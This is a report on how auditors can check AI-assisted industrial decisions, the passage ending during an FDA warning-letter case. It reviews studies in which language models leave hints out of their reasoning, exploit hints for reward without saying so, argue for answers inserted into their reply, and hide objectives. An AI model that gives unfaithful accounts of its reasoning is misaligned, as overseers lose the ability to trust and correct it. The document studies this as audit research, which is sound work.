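An auditor may want to know only whether the supplier used the model it claimed. Karvonen and colleagues offer a test that tolerates small numerical differences. The auditor gives a trusted copy of the model the prompt and the recorded answer, and checks at each position whether the copy would have produced the recorded token with the same seed. Over 98% of tokens matched when the supplier had followed the specification. Within 300 tokens, the test identified almost perfectly the answers from a model whose weights the supplier had stored in a less precise 4-bit form to save computing power. It was less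 reliable at detecting a slight change in temperature when the auditor and supplier used different GPUs.

The test requires a copy of the model, so it suits models with public weights. For a hosted model that the supplier keeps secret, *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes that an auditor send requests like any other customer, then require the supplier to prove mathematically how closely its answers fit the claimed model. This would need the supplier's cooperation, and the method tests the service over many requests, not one summary written in March. Proving every step of an answer is still far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of 18 days to prove an answer of 2,000 tokens, after 23 days of preparation.

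### When the old system no longer exists

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) notes that a firm using another company's model typically holds the logs, the prompts and the document store, but not the weights. Once the supplier retires the model, the firm cannot re-run it. The replacement's output is evidence about the replacement, not the retired model, even if their names are almost the same. The firm should therefore re-run the model as soon as an incident occurs, and its contract should require the supplier to give notice before withdrawing a version.

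Documents cause a similar problem, since a search of the firm's manuals a year later may find a section added because of the breakdown. If the firm saved the retrieved passages, the auditor can put them straight into the prompt. She can then test how the language model used the passages, but this won't tell her why the search found those and missed others.

Sensor data may survive only in the thinned-out form that the process historian keeps. An exact re-run is then impossible, but the auditor can sometimes get a useful answer. Suppose the historian holds a vibration reading of 3.0 mm/s and would have stored a new one after any change of more than 0.5. The true reading was between 2.5 and 3.5. If the model returns scores from 0.28 to 0.34 for values across that range, with the other inputs unchanged, the lost detail could not have raised the score above 0.40. If several inputs have gaps,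 she has to vary them together, and the range of possible scores may become too wide to help.

### Three grades of evidence

The more of the original computation an auditor can repeat, the more she can conclude. An identical re-run is the best evidence. If the stored score is 0.31 and the model returns 0.31 again from the recorded inputs, this model version very probably computed the stored score from those inputs. If someone had changed the stored score from 0.31 to 0.21, the re-run would reveal the change.

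If the output varies, the auditor can repeat the run many times and count the results. In a variation on the compressor case, a language model reads the maintenance notes and recommends deferral or overhaul. The log contains "defer". The auditor runs the recorded prompt 100 times, and 93 runs return "defer" and seven return "overhaul". She estimates that the model recommends deferral in 93% of runs, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 86% to 97%. The logged output is therefore typical, which supports the record but does not prove it. An entry of "overhaul" would also have been consistent with the test, because seven runs returned it.

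The seven runs show that chance alone could have changed the advice, which raises the question of whether someone at the firm reran the model until it gave the answer they wanted. Suppose instead that only seven runs in 100 returned "defer", but the log still contained "defer". A single run would produce that entry 7% of the time, but someone who ran the model up to ten times would have a 52% chance of getting it at least once. The auditor should therefore ask for the record of every call, including answers that nobody used.

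Percentages from re-runs apply only to the conditions under which the model was re-run. If the supplier returns a stored answer to repeated prompts, 100 re-runs may provide no more evidence than one. At temperature zero, 100 runs on a quiet Sunday may all agree even if runs on a busy Monday would differ, so it is better to spread the runs over several days.

If neither the model nor its inputs survive, the auditor has only the record. She can check its hash chain and compare it with the supplier's invoice or the work orders, but she can't test whether, or how often, the system would have returned "defer".

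### An output that never appears

Even if "overhaul" doesn't appear in any of the 100 re-runs, the auditor can't conclude that the model never recommends it. Let *p* be the true share of runs that return "overhaul". The chance of missing it in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − *p* is about −*p* when *p* is small, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

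The bound is 3% with 100 runs, 0.3% with 1,000 and 0.1% with 3,000. In the Feynman experiment, eight of 1,000 answers had "New York City" at the point where the answers first differed. At that rate, an auditor who made only 100 runs would have had a 45% chance of never seeing it.

The rule also helps when the log contains an output that the re-runs never produce. If the log says "overhaul" and 1,000 re-runs all return "defer", then either the original run produced an output that occurs in less than about 0.3% of runs, the original conditions were different, or the record is wrong. The auditor has reason to look for a changed setting before she suspects forgery. She should count recommendations rather than whole texts, because an exact text may be rare even when nothing is wrong.

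### What a counterfactual test adds

Reproducing an output confirms that the model returns it for the recorded inputs, but does not explain it. If a loose sensor fed the model false readings, the re-run will use them again and return the same 0.31. The repeated score also does not show whether vibration, temperature or running hours mattered most.

A counterfactual test is a re-run with one input changed, to see whether the output depends on it. Suppose the auditor raises the vibration reading from 3 to 6 mm/s and the score rises from 0.31 to 0.46. Then the score for this machine depends on vibration, and a reading of 6 would have led to an overhaul even at the new threshold. She can test the software around the model in the same way, by keeping the original readings and changing the threshold back to 0.30.

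When a model's output varies by chance, an auditor comparing two versions of an input needs to run the model many times on each. Suppose 93 of 100 runs return "defer" with the original notes, and 71 of 100 do so after she deletes a remark about a noisy bearing. Chance is very unlikely to explain that drop, though it could easily explain a drop from 93 to 90. The drop to 71 would also be odd, because a remark about noise should make deferral less likely, so she would want to read the outputs.

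If an auditor changes one input, reruns the model and gets the same output, that input may still have mattered. Suppose a system recommends an overhaul if either vibration or bearing temperature is above its limit, and both are. Lowering only one of them below its limit leaves the recommendation unchanged. An auditor who tests one input at a time would conclude that neither matters, although together they fully determine the result.

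Changing one input alone can also mislead the auditor when inputs are correlated. When a compressor works harder, its vibration, temperature and power consumption usually rise together. If she raises only the vibration, she may describe a machine unlike any in the training data, and the output may reflect little more than how the model happens to extrapolate. She may also create an impossible combination. For example, if the model receives both the average and the maximum vibration for the day, and she raises the average from 3 to 8 mm/s but leaves the maximum at 5 mm/s, the average exceeds the maximum. She can avoid impossible combinations by changing the raw readings and running the preparation software again, or by using a complete set of readings from a similar machine.

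*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) warns that many methods of this kind fail to identify reliably which inputs cause an output. Even a sound test shows only how the model responds to its inputs. For example, lowering the vibration figure in a compressor's file can lower the predicted risk, but that doesn't show whether the compressor would have survived if it had vibrated less.

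### Two rules that fit the same log

An auditor who can't re-run the model may be unable to work out its rule, even from a long output log. In a hypothetical example, she has 2,000 recommendations for compressors, along with each machine's vibration and running hours since its last overhaul. The rules "overhaul if vibration is above 7 mm/s" and "overhaul after more than 8,000 running hours" both fit the log perfectly, because in this plant the same machines exceeded both thresholds.

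| Machine | Entries in the log | Vibration rule | Running-hours rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low vibration, few hours | 1,740, all "defer" | Defer | Defer |
| Strong vibration, many hours | 260, all "overhaul" | Overhaul | Overhaul |
| Strong vibration, few hours | None | Overhaul | Defer |

Then the plant installs a new compressor with a badly aligned shaft. After 200 hours it vibrates at 9 mm/s. Under the vibration rule the system recommends an overhaul, and under the running-hours rule it lets the machine run. Nothing in the 2,000 entries shows which will happen, and another 200,000 entries of the same two kinds would not help. (An old machine that ran smoothly would separate the rules too, but the log doesn't contain one of those either.)

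The same problem arises with any log that doesn't cover every possible input. Suppose a system takes ten yes-or-no inputs, which allow 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, and always gives the same yes-or-no answer to the same combination. If the log covers 1,000 combinations, the system could answer either way on each of the other 24, so 2^24, or about 16.8 million, rules agree with every entry. An engineer can dismiss most of these as absurd, but she needs her knowledge of compressors to do so. Even that doesn't settle the compressor example, because both rules there are sensible.

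One counterfactual test could distinguish the running-hours rule from the vibration rule. The auditor enters data for a new machine with strong vibration, which is unusual but physically possible. If the system returns "overhaul", the running-hours rule is wrong. The test doesn't prove the vibration rule, because the system might, for example, ignore vibration during the first 100 hours, when new machines settle in.

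An auditor can learn even less from a log that contains only predicted classes. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) shows two models that give the same yes-or-no prediction in every case, yet for one of those cases one model estimates a risk of 9.3% and the other 40.0%.

### Equally good models can disagree

The same gap exists when a supplier trains the model. The training data are also a finite set of cases, and several models may fit them about equally well. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, distinguish two consequences. The first is the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's term for competing models that explain the same data differently, as the vibration and running-hours rules do. The second is predictive multiplicity, in which models with nearly the same accuracy give conflicting predictions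 for some of the cases.

"Predictive Multiplicity in Classification" uses two measures of how much models of similar accuracy disagree. Ambiguity is the share of cases for which at least one competing model would give a different prediction from the firm's model. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if the firm switched to a single competing model. The paper tested simple linear models on a well-known dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. A model only 1% less accurate than the best one changed the predictions for over 17% of people, and the choice among such models affected the predictions for 44%.

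Two models answering a yes-or-no question can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their accuracy limits how often they disagree. If the best compressor model errs in 5% of the training cases and a competitor in 6%, they can differ in at most 11%. An audit of a single decision must establish whether the models disagree about that particular compressor. An auditor with the training data could train 50 models of similar accuracy and run K-201's readings through each. If 49 recommend deferral, the advice hardly depended on which model the supplier chose. If only 26 do, the training data did not determine the recommendation, even though the log records only "defer".

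D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, study what happens when such models are used in new conditions. They call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on test data similar to the training data. Their simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate *β* and the average number of days *D* that a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, the case numbers can be used to estimate only the growth rate, *β* − 1/*D*. A transmission rate of 0.3 with 10 infectious days and a transmission rate of 0.7 with two both give a growth rate of 0.2, so they fit the early data equally well. Yet in the standard epidemic model, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and under 5% in the second.

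D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in practical systems. They trained ten models to detect eye disease in retinal photographs; the models differed only in the random starting values used in the last stage of training. The models' performance varied more on photographs from a camera type absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set. Two models gave about equally reliable risk estimates for the four familiar cameras but differed markedly on the new one. A new type of compressor could expose the same kind of difference in a maintenance system. They recommend testing directly for the behaviour users need, which here would mean including new machines with strong vibration in the acceptance test.

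### How much access does an auditor need?

Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits need more than black-box access, which only lets the auditor send inputs and read outputs. No finite number of queries can guarantee how a system will behave without further assumptions, and the results depend on which queries the auditor thinks of. The auditor also cannot test parts of the system separately, such as a filter that alters the model's output. Casper and colleagues recommend white-box access to the weights and internal calculations, and "outside-the-box" access to the training data, documentation and details of how the firm uses the system.

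Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, give more weight to what queries can achieve. They regard black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit. It protects trade secrets, costs less than the alternatives and lets auditors use the same test on different kinds of model. It also lets them test the system the firm is running, which documents about its training may not describe. Cen and Alur accept that queries are not always enough, for instance to judge what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. The two papers disagree mainly about where an auditor should start and how often she will need more than queries.

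Later results give some support to both. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. Since the successful team had both, the exercise doesn't show whether the weights or the data made the difference. The paper also cites a comparison in which methods for detecting deception did only slightly better when they used a model's internals than when they used its outputs. It treats access as one resource among several, alongside the auditor's data and the capacity of her tests.

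In the compressor case, an auditor would gain most from the right to run her own inputs through the exact model version the firm used. She could then reproduce the score and distinguish the vibration rule from the running-hours rule on the cases she cares about. Seeing the weights would add a good deal if the model were a small decision tree that an engineer can read, but much less if it were a large neural network.

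## Do recorded explanations show why the model gave its output?

A firm can store an explanation with each output. For a numerical model or an image classifier, this is usually a feature attribution, which uses numbers or a heat map to estimate how much each input contributed to the output. For a language model, it is the step-by-step reasoning the model writes before or with its answer. If the firm no longer has the model, the stored explanation may be the only direct evidence of why the compressor scored 0.31 or why the summary recommended deferral.

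### How a Shapley value divides up a score

SHAP, one of the most common attribution methods, uses Shapley values from game theory, which divide a joint result among its contributors. Suppose the compressor's risk model had only two inputs, vibration and bearing temperature. The average score for all compressors in the training data is 0.10, and K-201 scores 0.31, so SHAP divides the difference of 0.21 between the two inputs.

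The program starts with typical values and enters K-201's own readings one at a time. The average score is 0.16 with K-201's vibration and typical temperatures, and 0.22 with its temperature and typical vibration. The amount each reading adds depends on which one the program enters first, so it tries both orders and averages the amounts for each reading.

| Order of entry | Vibration adds | Temperature adds |
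|---|---|---|
| Vibration, then temperature | 0.16 − 0.10 = 0.06 | 0.31 − 0.16 = 0.15 |
| Temperature, then vibration | 0.31 − 0.22 = 0.09 | 0.22 − 0.10 = 0.12 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.075 | 0.135 |

The two Shapley values add up to 0.21, and the record would list temperature as the main contributor. With 40 inputs there are about 1.1 trillion combinations of typical and actual values, so programs usually use a sample. Two runs of the same program can therefore give slightly different attributions for the same score.

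The result also depends on the baseline, which is the set of cases the program compares the machine with. If the baseline were compressors that later broke down, with an average score of 0.55, the attributions for K-201 would add up to −0.24. Together, the readings that raised the score in the first comparison would now lower it. Both calculations are valid, so a stored attribution is nearly impossible to interpret without its baseline.

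### LIME and heat maps

LIME, another common method, makes many slightly altered copies of the input and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. For K-201, LIME might show that the score rises by 0.04 for each additional mm/s of vibration. This number is a slope near the machine's current condition, whereas the Shapley value of 0.075 is a share of the difference between K-201's score and an average machine's. The two numbers therefore need not match.

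Heat maps for images often use gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a pixel became very slightly brighter. The software colours the pixels with the largest values. One variant, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline image, often a completely black one, and adds up the gradients as the baseline is gradually changed into the real image. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula that multiplies each pixel's total by the difference between that pixel and the baseline, so a black pixel compared with a black baseline always gets zero. In a photograph of a weld, a dark crack could remain almost uncoloured even if the model rejected the part because of it.

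### Methods that disagree about the same output

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues measured how often explanation methods contradict each other. They applied six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, to models trained on four datasets covering criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For each prediction, they checked whether two methods named the same most important inputs, ranked them in the same order and gave them the same sign.

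The methods often disagreed. For a neural network that classified defendants using only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for some defendants. For the news classifier, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words in the same position. Agreement on photographs depended on the size of the image regions. LIME and SHAP agreed closely on large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90, while two gradient methods that worked on single pixels had almost no correlation (0.001).

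Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often encountered such disagreements between explanations. In a separate study, participants saw pairs of conflicting explanations and were asked which to trust. In 86% of the responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

None of the datasets came from a factory, but the compressor's table of readings is more like the defendants' data than like text or photographs. Krishna and colleagues found more disagreement for loan applicants, who had 20 inputs, than for defendants, who had seven, so disagreement may also be worse with the compressor's 40. A firm that calculates several attributions after a breakdown could keep the one that suits it best. It should therefore choose the method, baseline and software version in advance and record all three.

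One response is to train the model so that the explanation methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a training method that lets developers control how much they disagree. An engineer would then not have to choose between conflicting lists, but two methods can agree and both mislead her. Agreement is especially weak evidence when the methods perform similar calculations, as some gradient methods do.

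*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a developer can also deliberately build a model for which both methods produce misleading explanations. An auditor should therefore be cautious about attributions from a supplier that has an interest in the outcome, and calculate her own if she can query the model.

### Different rules with the same attributions

A correct Shapley value may not show what the model would have done if one reading had been different. Suppose a system returns 1 for "overhaul" and 0 for "defer", and a machine's vibration and temperature are both above their limits. The system may return "overhaul" when either reading is too high, or only when both are. If the baseline is a machine with both readings within their limits, each reading gets a Shapley value of 0.5 under either rule. But bringing one reading back within its limit would change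 the output to "defer" only if the system requires both to be too high.

| Readings above their limits | Rule "either is enough" | Rule "both are needed" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Vibration only | 1 | 0 |
| Temperature only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each input | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The reading that the program enters first adds 1 under the "either" rule and nothing under the "both" rule, while the second adds nothing under "either" and 1 under "both". Each reading therefore averages 0.5 in both cases. Under the "either" rule, the attribution at least credits both readings, unlike a counterfactual test that changes only one at a time. But an engineer can't tell from the attribution whether fixing the vibration alone would have changed the recommendation to "defer", which a single re-run with normal vibration would show.

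Bilodeau and colleagues prove a much more general result of this kind for attribution methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A complete method's attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output for the baseline. With a linear method, if a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's attribution depends only on that input's effect.

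Suppose an auditor wants to use an attribution to tell whether a little more vibration would raise or lower the score. For each method of judging, one can ask how often it is sure to recognise a model that raises the score (its sensitivity) and one that doesn't (its specificity), even for the least favourable model of each kind. Bilodeau and colleagues show that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

If she is sure to recognise 80% of the first kind, she is sure to recognise at most 20% of the second. She could do as well by ignoring the attribution and answering "raises" at random 80% of the time. This is because the attributions have to account for the whole distance from the baseline, whereas her question concerns only values close to the present reading. Two models can have the same attributions and still slope in opposite directions at that reading.

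The theorem applies to models flexible enough to combine such slopes freely, including neural networks of reasonable size, but not to plain linear models, for which most methods give the right answer. Because the theorem describes the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on eight ordinary datasets, with ten networks per dataset. They varied single inputs by up to 10% of their range to see how the output actually changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing. LIME and plain gradients could do better on simple tables of numbers, but on images every method did about as well as guessing.

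The image tests treated single pixels as inputs, so they are weaker evidence about whether a heat map can draw attention to a whole region, such as a label. For tables of readings like the compressor's, the results are a strong reason not to infer from an attribution how a small change in a reading would have affected the output. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what question to answer and then querying the model many times.

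*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the problem arises even in much simpler models, as soon as one group of inputs is correlated. As a partial remedy, it proposes attributing the output to groups of inputs. For a compressor, the groups might be "readings that rise with load" and "maintenance history". The explanation would be less detailed, but it wouldn't have to divide the attribution among vibration, temperature and power consumption when all three rise together.

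### Finding the model that looks at the label

Attributions are still useful for finding things to test. Suppose a camera system rejects faulty welds, and one production line sticks a yellow label next to each seam. An engineer looks at the heat maps of 200 rejected parts, and in 180 of them the brightest area is the label. She suspects that this line had more faulty welds when the supplier collected its training photographs, and that the model therefore learned to associate the label with a fault.

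She covers the labels in the 180 images with a grey patch and runs the model again. If 150 of the parts now pass, the model's output depended on that area. She also puts the same patch on bare metal elsewhere as a control, because an unfamiliar grey square could change the output by itself. If the parts still fail with the label covered, the heat maps highlighted an area that didn't determine the result. Even so, she probably wouldn't have thought to test the label without them.

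A heat map that highlights the weld doesn't show that the model ignored the label, because the attribution method may have missed the label's influence. This limits what a drug maker could learn from the attributions that the draft EU manufacturing rules call for during testing. Reviewing many of them before the model goes into use is still a sensible way to look for suspicious patterns.

If a firm can keep and re-run a model, it has little need to store an attribution for every output, because an auditor can calculate attributions later with whatever method and baseline she wants. They are worth storing if the model may become unavailable, or if the reviewer saw them on screen.

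### Testing reasoning text with hints

In the compressor case, a different model computed the score, so the language model's reasoning text can at most explain the summary, not the score. If the text attributes the score of 0.31 to "stable vibration", that is a guess unless the prompt contained an attribution for the score.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines the faithfulness of a reasoning text as the extent to which its written steps correspond to the reasoning mechanisms the model actually used. A text can be unfaithful even if every sentence in it is true. For example, a model might recommend deferring an overhaul and give as its reason that vibration has been steady for six weeks. That may be true, but the model might have recommended the overhaul if a planner's note in the prompt had not mentioned a shortage of crews.

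Researchers can't easily observe a model's mechanisms, so they often test faithfulness with hints. They ask the model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, usually a wrong one. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they infer that the hint caused the switch and check whether the reasoning text mentions it. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), for instance, the model judges whether the person who wrote an online post behaved badly, and the hint is a sentence saying that an expert thinks the person did not.

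Turpin and colleagues established this kind of test in 2023. They found that hints, such as an answer from a supposed expert, changed models' answers without appearing in the reasoning text. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, extended the test in 2025 in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using six kinds of hint and two models trained to write long reasoning texts. When a hint had changed the answer, the text mentioned this in 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). In another experiment, models learned during training to exploit hints for a higher reward, and their texts mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

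### Newer results, and why the rates vary

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions and the same six kinds of hint. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. The reasoning text acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these, and the rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models were not consistently more faithful.

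The rate of acknowledgement also varied with the kind of hint. Texts acknowledged about 79% of hints that claimed to come from a stolen answer key, 54% of those that cited a professor's opinion, and 36% of those that told the model it had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. An ordinary maintenance file is full of engineers' opinions and earlier recommendations, which are closer to the second and third kinds of hint. Young also cites a test with logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

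These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to his more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. When he used a different procedure to classify the same 10,276 texts, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%. He also ran each question only once without a hint, so a few answers may have changed by chance. In those cases, an explanation that did not mention the hint would have been accurate. This could matter most for the hint about an earlier conversation, which changed only 650 of 5,976 answers.

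*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes attempts to make models mention hints more often by altering their internal calculations. More mentions don't always make an explanation more faithful, because a model might then mention a hint that had not affected its answer. Even with these alterations, the rate at which a hint influenced the answer without being mentioned ranged from about 19% to 77% and depended strongly on the hint.

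Unfaithful explanations also occur without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* describes models that give the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and support it with different arguments. An auditor could ask a maintenance assistant whether pump A is more worn than pump B, and then whether B is more worn than A. If it answers "yes" to both, at least one explanation supports a false conclusion, and the model may simply tend to say yes.

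### What the final answer leaves out

Young also searched the reasoning texts and the final answers separately for words that referred to the hint. This measure is cruder than the one behind his main results, because a text can contain the word "professor" without any statement that the professor's view determined the answer. On average, the words appeared in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers.

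| Model | Text acknowledges the hint (main measure) | Hint words in the reasoning text | Hint words in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

A firm that keeps only the summary its manager saw could therefore lose most references to such influences. It should also keep the reasoning text and record whether the supplier shortened it.

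An auditor can run a hint test on the plant's own system. Suppose that 40 of 100 runs on a borderline machine recommend deferral without a hint, and 75 of 100 do when the sentence "The plant manager would prefer to wait" is added. If the added sentence only ever pushes the model towards deferral, it caused about 35 of the 75 deferrals. If only nine of the 75 texts mention the manager's preference, at least about 26 omit something that decided the result. The auditor can't tell which ones, because about 40 of the deferrals would have happened without the hint. The test shows how far to trust this system's texts in general. It may show that the text from the day of the breakdown deserves little weight, but it can't establish that it was unfaithful.

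*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) relays a more basic objection to such tests, that they measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another and not how the model works internally. This matters less to an auditor than to a researcher. If a planner's note changed the recommendation and the explanation left it out, the auditor has an important finding even without knowing how the model processed the note.

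### When the answer depends on the text

Reasoning text can still be useful. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 post in which METR, an organisation that tests AI models, argued that such text may be highly informative even when it is "unfaithful". The text can reveal a mistake without reproducing the computation exactly. If the compressor summary's reasoning text includes "the limit is 8,000 hours" and the manual gives 6,000, the auditor has a specific error to investigate. She can correct the figure and run the model again to check whether the error affected the recommendation.

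The argument is strongest for tasks that the model can't do without writing. A language model performs a fixed number of calculation steps for each token, so for a longer calculation it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. For example, it may need written subtotals to correctly add up the running hours from twelve work orders and compare the total with a limit. But it can classify "bearing failed, shaft seized" as bad news without writing anything first, so any explanation it writes may have played no part in producing the answer.

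*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) measured how often a model's answer depended on its written steps. Three of the four models tested usually didn't need the steps on ordinary tasks. The steps mattered more when the evidence conflicted, as in a film review that praised the story and condemned the acting. They were necessary in 28% to 35% of those cases. One of the three models, GPT-OSS-120B, needed them in 43% of cases on artificial arithmetic problems with several stages. The fourth model, MiniMax-M2.5, needed them in at least 66% of cases on every task, even for one-word reviews.

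Industrial decisions often involve conflicting evidence, such as a hot bearing with steady vibration, so reasoning text may be more useful for them than for easy questions. But even at 35%, most answers don't depend on the written steps. GPT-OSS-120B also had one of the highest acknowledgement rates in Young's test, so a model can reliably mention an influence even when its answers don't depend on much of what it writes.

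An auditor who can run the model can test a particular text in a similar way. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which links the role of reasoning text to task difficulty, inserts an error into the text and lets the model continue. Suppose the recorded text says "6,200 hours since the last overhaul, so 1,800 remain". The auditor changes this to "7,900 hours, so 100 remain" and lets the model finish. If it now recommends an overhaul, the conclusion depended on that step. If it still recommends a six-month deferral without correcting the figure, the step probably had little effect. As with other counterfactual tests, she needs several runs of each version.

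Newer models may offer less of this evidence. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning text of GPT-6 Astra was substantially less useful for monitoring than that of earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

### Asking the model afterwards

After a breakdown, someone may ask the model why it recommended deferral. Its reply is a new output written after the decision, so it could not have contributed to that decision. Reasoning text that the model wrote before its answer could have affected the answer.

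Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, compared a model's explanation of its answer with its internal computation. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

To trace the actual computation, the researchers built a substitute for parts of the model out of "features", components that often respond to a recognisable concept. They then mapped how the features influenced each other and found two parallel routes. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ended in 5. Together they gave 95, and the researchers found no sign of the carried 1. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and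 Tegmark studied three other models, which also appear to add differently from the method taught in school, by representing numbers as points on a spiral.

Claude's reply described a correct way to add the numbers, so an auditor who checked the arithmetic would have found no error. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process. A maintenance model could likewise give a textbook account of vibration analysis after reaching its recommendation another way.

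The model may even defend a choice it did not make. In Anthropic's July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between options with no obvious right answer, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. Where it had a clear preference, they inserted the opposite choice at the start of its reply. The model went on to argue for the inserted choice in 88% of cases. It did so in 3% of comparison cases, where the inserted statement was plainly wrong, such as a false capital city.

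Whether to overhaul a compressor now or next month is often a matter of judgement. An auditor who asks the model to explain its recommendation could ask again with a copy of the record in which she has changed "defer" to "overhaul". If the model gives equally confident explanations for both, they are not evidence for either. She should also note whether she asked in the original session or a new one. In a new session the model has only the text she gives it, and the supplier may have replaced the version that made the recommendation. People's accounts of their own reasons also have weaknesses, but a manager can remember things that nobody wrote down.

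### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal calculations, could give auditors evidence that doesn't depend on the model's own account. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, and multiply it by 5. They also told it that a person had worked through the problem by hand and got 4. The model's written working looked like an ordinary calculation, but internally it had divided the suggested 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it then gave as the cosine. Suppressing the internal features involved made that value less likely, which supports this reading.

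In the compressor case, such an analysis might show that the summary model started from the planner's wish to defer and produced reasons to support it. But Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are their successes. They also had a good idea in advance of what they would find, which an auditor often won't have.

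*Verbalizable Representations* introduces the Jacobian lens, a method that needs less computation. It converts the numbers inside the model at a given point into a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to write, immediately or later. The researchers calculate one table of numbers for each layer of the model from a thousand sample texts, and can then use the tables on any prompt. The lists can include words that appear nowhere in the output. For instance, when the model processed a program with a bug or a search result with hidden malicious instructions, the lists contained words showing that it had detected the problem.

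Suppose the prompt for the compressor summary mentioned the new threshold and the summary left it out. If "threshold" or "changed" ranked high in the lists during drafting, the model had probably registered the change and still omitted it. If the words were missing, the auditor could conclude less, because the lens only finds concepts with one-token names, some of its lists make no sense to people, and well-practised computations may not show up in it at all. For reasons like these, the paper does not claim that the method is sufficient for monitoring a model.

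A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own computers could use the lens in an audit. An auditor can run the recorded prompt and answer through the same weights to recalculate the model's internal numbers, apart from small rounding differences, so the firm doesn't need to have saved them. This works even if the model made random choices when it generated the answer, because the recorded text includes the results of those choices. A firm can't do this with a hosted model because it lacks the weights. It could negotiate a right to have the supplier run such an analysis after an accident, but the auditor would then have to trust the supplier's report.

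## What does a recorded human approval show?

The firm has an entry recording the shift manager's approval of the deferral. The entry shows that someone using her account accepted the item at 14:03:24, but not whether she read the summary, understood it, agreed with it or had the power to refuse.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites an argument that a person oversees an AI system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions. She has the causal power to change what happens. She has epistemic access, meaning she understands the system and the situation well enough. She has enough self-control to act on her own judgement despite tiredness or distraction. Her intentions also fit the role, for instance because she cares more about catching errors than about clearing the queue. An approval entry is weak evidence of causal power, since the screen presumably had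 a button for refusing, and it provides almost no evidence that she met the other three conditions.

### The FDA's letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab

Some firms skip the review altogether. In October 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. According to the FDA's *Warning Letter 320-26-58* (2 April 2026), the firm told investigators that it had used AI agents to help comply with the agency's rules. The agents created product specifications, procedures, and master production or control records, which contain the instructions for making and checking a drug.

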